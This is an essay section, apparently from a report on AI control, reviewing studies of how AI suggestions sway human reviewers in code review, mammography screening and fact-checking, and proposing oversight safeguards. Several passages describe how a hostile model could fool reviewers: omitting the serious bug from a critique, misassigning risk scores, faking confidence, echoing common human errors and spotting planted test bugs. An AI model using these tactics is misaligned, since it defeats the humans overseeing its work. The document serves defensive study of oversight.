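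When the AI is usually right, its help can do much more good than harm. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* covers 1,300 assessments in which clinicians made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. After seeing it, they corrected 384 mistakes and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. The AI had contradicted the clinicians in only 13 of those 46 cases. But the balance of good and harm depends on how often the AI is wrong, which a hostile model can control.

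### Critiques written by models

A model can also help a reviewer by listing problems instead of giving an overall verdict. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique code. To test it, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed programs with or without CriticGPT's comments.

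CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than contractors working alone, who spent about 50 minutes on a typical program. It also reported more nonexistent problems and more trivial ones. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors who started from its critique wrote reviews about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's, with fewer false alarms. They still reported more false alarms than unaided contractors, so they must have accepted some of CriticGPT's.

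Accepting a false alarm leads someone to waste time on good code or reject it, while missing a bug lets bad code through. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more false alarms, and the researchers could adjust the length to choose a balance between the two.

They also tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person who saw the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second person gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison probably overstates how much critiques help people find problems, because the 24% covers only answers CriticGPT had flagged. Bad critiques may also have persuaded some reviewers.

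A critique can also draw attention away from whatever it omits. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT often deleted its comments but less often added their own. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested this more directly by planting problems in programs and giving some reviewers a review by ChatGPT. On average, ChatGPT missed more than half of the planted problems. The reviewers who were given its review found barely any of the problems it had missed, and no more problems in total than reviewers working without it. A later summary in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that the automated reviews led people to find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

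Current models find far more bugs than ChatGPT did in 2024, but this doesn't help when a model deliberately leaves a bug out of its critique. A hostile critic could list ten real but minor problems and omit the serious one. The reviewer would reasonably think the critique was useful, and these results suggest they probably wouldn't look much further.

### A randomised test of pruning in breast screening

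Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI could decide which scans need only one reader. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. According to Lund University, the AI gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

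ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises the trial's earlier results, in which AI support reduced the screen-reading workload by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%. If the saving came entirely from skipping second readings, about 88% of the scans had a single reader.

Screening can find cancers that would never have caused symptoms, so detecting more cancers doesn't necessarily mean missing fewer dangerous ones. The main outcome was therefore *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of a woman's last screening. The final results are in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

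| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval-cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, so it passed. The results don't show that AI reduces interval cancers, because they are also compatible with an 18% increase.

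Pruning was relatively safe here because it removed only the second reader, so a radiologist still read every scan. The trial tested the risk scores and the marks together, so their separate effects can't be worked out from the totals. Radiologists may have found the extra cancers because of the marks and missed a few others because fewer scans got a second reading.

The trial is good evidence about an AI that makes accidental errors, used on similar women by similar radiologists, but it provides little evidence about a hostile model. The women in the AI group had about 420 cancers, including the 82 or so interval cancers. A model that gave low scores to exactly those women would be wrong about fewer than 1% of the 53,000 in the group, yet it could send every cancer to a single reader and leave the suspicious places unmarked. The trial doesn't show how many cancers the single readers would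 then miss, because the AI's scores were mostly informative. Even a much larger trial of the same AI wouldn't show this, since it would measure the same accidental errors more precisely.

Jain and colleagues tested a more drastic form of pruning, in which people judged only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, and the AI's verdict stood on the other 1,638. The AI alone was right on 87.7% of all the sentences. Using the majority verdict of several people on the 280 raised this to 89.3%, and showing those people the AI's quotations raised it to 91.3%.

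People and the AI together did better than either did alone. But the figures imply that the AI was wrong on about 125 of the sentences that nobody checked, which is about three quarters of the remaining errors. A hostile model could also get answers past the human checkers by reporting high confidence in them.

### Judging before seeing the hint

One remedy for over-reliance is to have people reach their own verdict before they see the model's. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which engaging with a task first reduced over-reliance but took more effort.

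Having checkers judge first isn't enough by itself. Participants in the eardrum study gave their own diagnosis first and still abandoned more than half of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them. An overseer could keep the first verdict on record and treat any disagreement as a reason for another review, so that a hint can lead to more checks but can't overturn a rejection.

A disagreement rule can't catch mistakes that the person and the model share. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a study of pathologists estimating how much of a sample was tumour. When the AI's advice matched a pathologist's wrong estimate, the pathologist became more attached to that estimate. A hostile model that could predict common human mistakes might deliberately agree with them.

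### Pointing to a place without giving a verdict

The quotations in the Google DeepMind experiment are the closest match to a seed, because people used them to see where to look and then reached their own verdict. A program also checked that each quotation appeared word for word in the search results. The AI wasn't trying to mislead anyone, but a hostile AI could quote accurately from unreliable pages or leave out the passage that mattered.

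Marking a spot on an image can imply that something is wrong there. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans with and without an AI's marks. On scans where the AI marked harmless spots, inexperienced readers rated 23.3% as unremarkable, down from 63.3% without the marks. The share fell from 60% to 46.7% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% for very experienced ones.

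The benefit of quotations may also be temporary. Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment after the raters had practised and their unaided accuracy across all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing raters the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

The International AI Safety Report cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when this took extra effort. The checker's interface should therefore make rejecting a suggestion as easy as accepting it. A form that requires a written reason only for disagreeing with the model would make rejecting harder.

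### Planting errors to test the reviewers

An overseer can mix known errors into the work and count how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, described earlier, did this with one dangerous command per person. If reviewers catch only 60 of 100 planted errors, the overseer has direct evidence that their approval is unreliable, and can correct an audit that would otherwise assume their labels are right. The experiments here used planted errors to measure reviewers, so they don't show whether regular tests would make people more careful.

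The estimate applies to real errors only if the planted errors resemble them. McAleese and colleagues found that their inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to spot than the bugs people had already found in ChatGPT's code. They asked the contractors to choose bugs that a critic missed in at least one of three attempts, which made the test harder for the critic too.

A hostile model might learn to recognise the bugs planted to test reviewers. McAleese and colleagues also trained models to tell whether someone had tampered with a program. Small models struggled, but larger ones did steadily better. A model that recognised planted bugs could point them all out and stay silent about its own, so the reviewers would score well on the test but miss the real problem. An overseer can make this harder by planting bugs only after the model has written its hints, so that the score reflects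 what reviewers find without its help.

### A second reader who doesn't see the hint

Adding a second reader helps less if both see the same misleading suggestion. In the eardrum study, participants were wrong 75% of the time after a wrong suggestion and 59% of the time on the same photographs without one. If two readers' errors were otherwise independent, both would be wrong 56% of the time when both saw the wrong suggestion, 44% when only one did, and 35% when neither did. Real errors are not fully independent, because some photographs are hard for everyone.

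In the Google DeepMind experiment, taking the majority verdict of several unaided raters raised accuracy on all the sentences from 75.1% to 80.6%. In a separate round on the 280 difficult sentences, raters saw the AI's quotations but not its verdict, and taking the majority verdict raised accuracy from 75.1% to 84.5%.

Having an independent reader check every item would use up much of the time that the hints save. The overseer could instead give a random sample to people who haven't seen the model's output. Suppose reviewers with hints approve 98% of the sampled actions and reviewers without hints approve 95%. The difference shows that the hints are changing verdicts, and the overseer can examine the disputed actions to find out which group was right.
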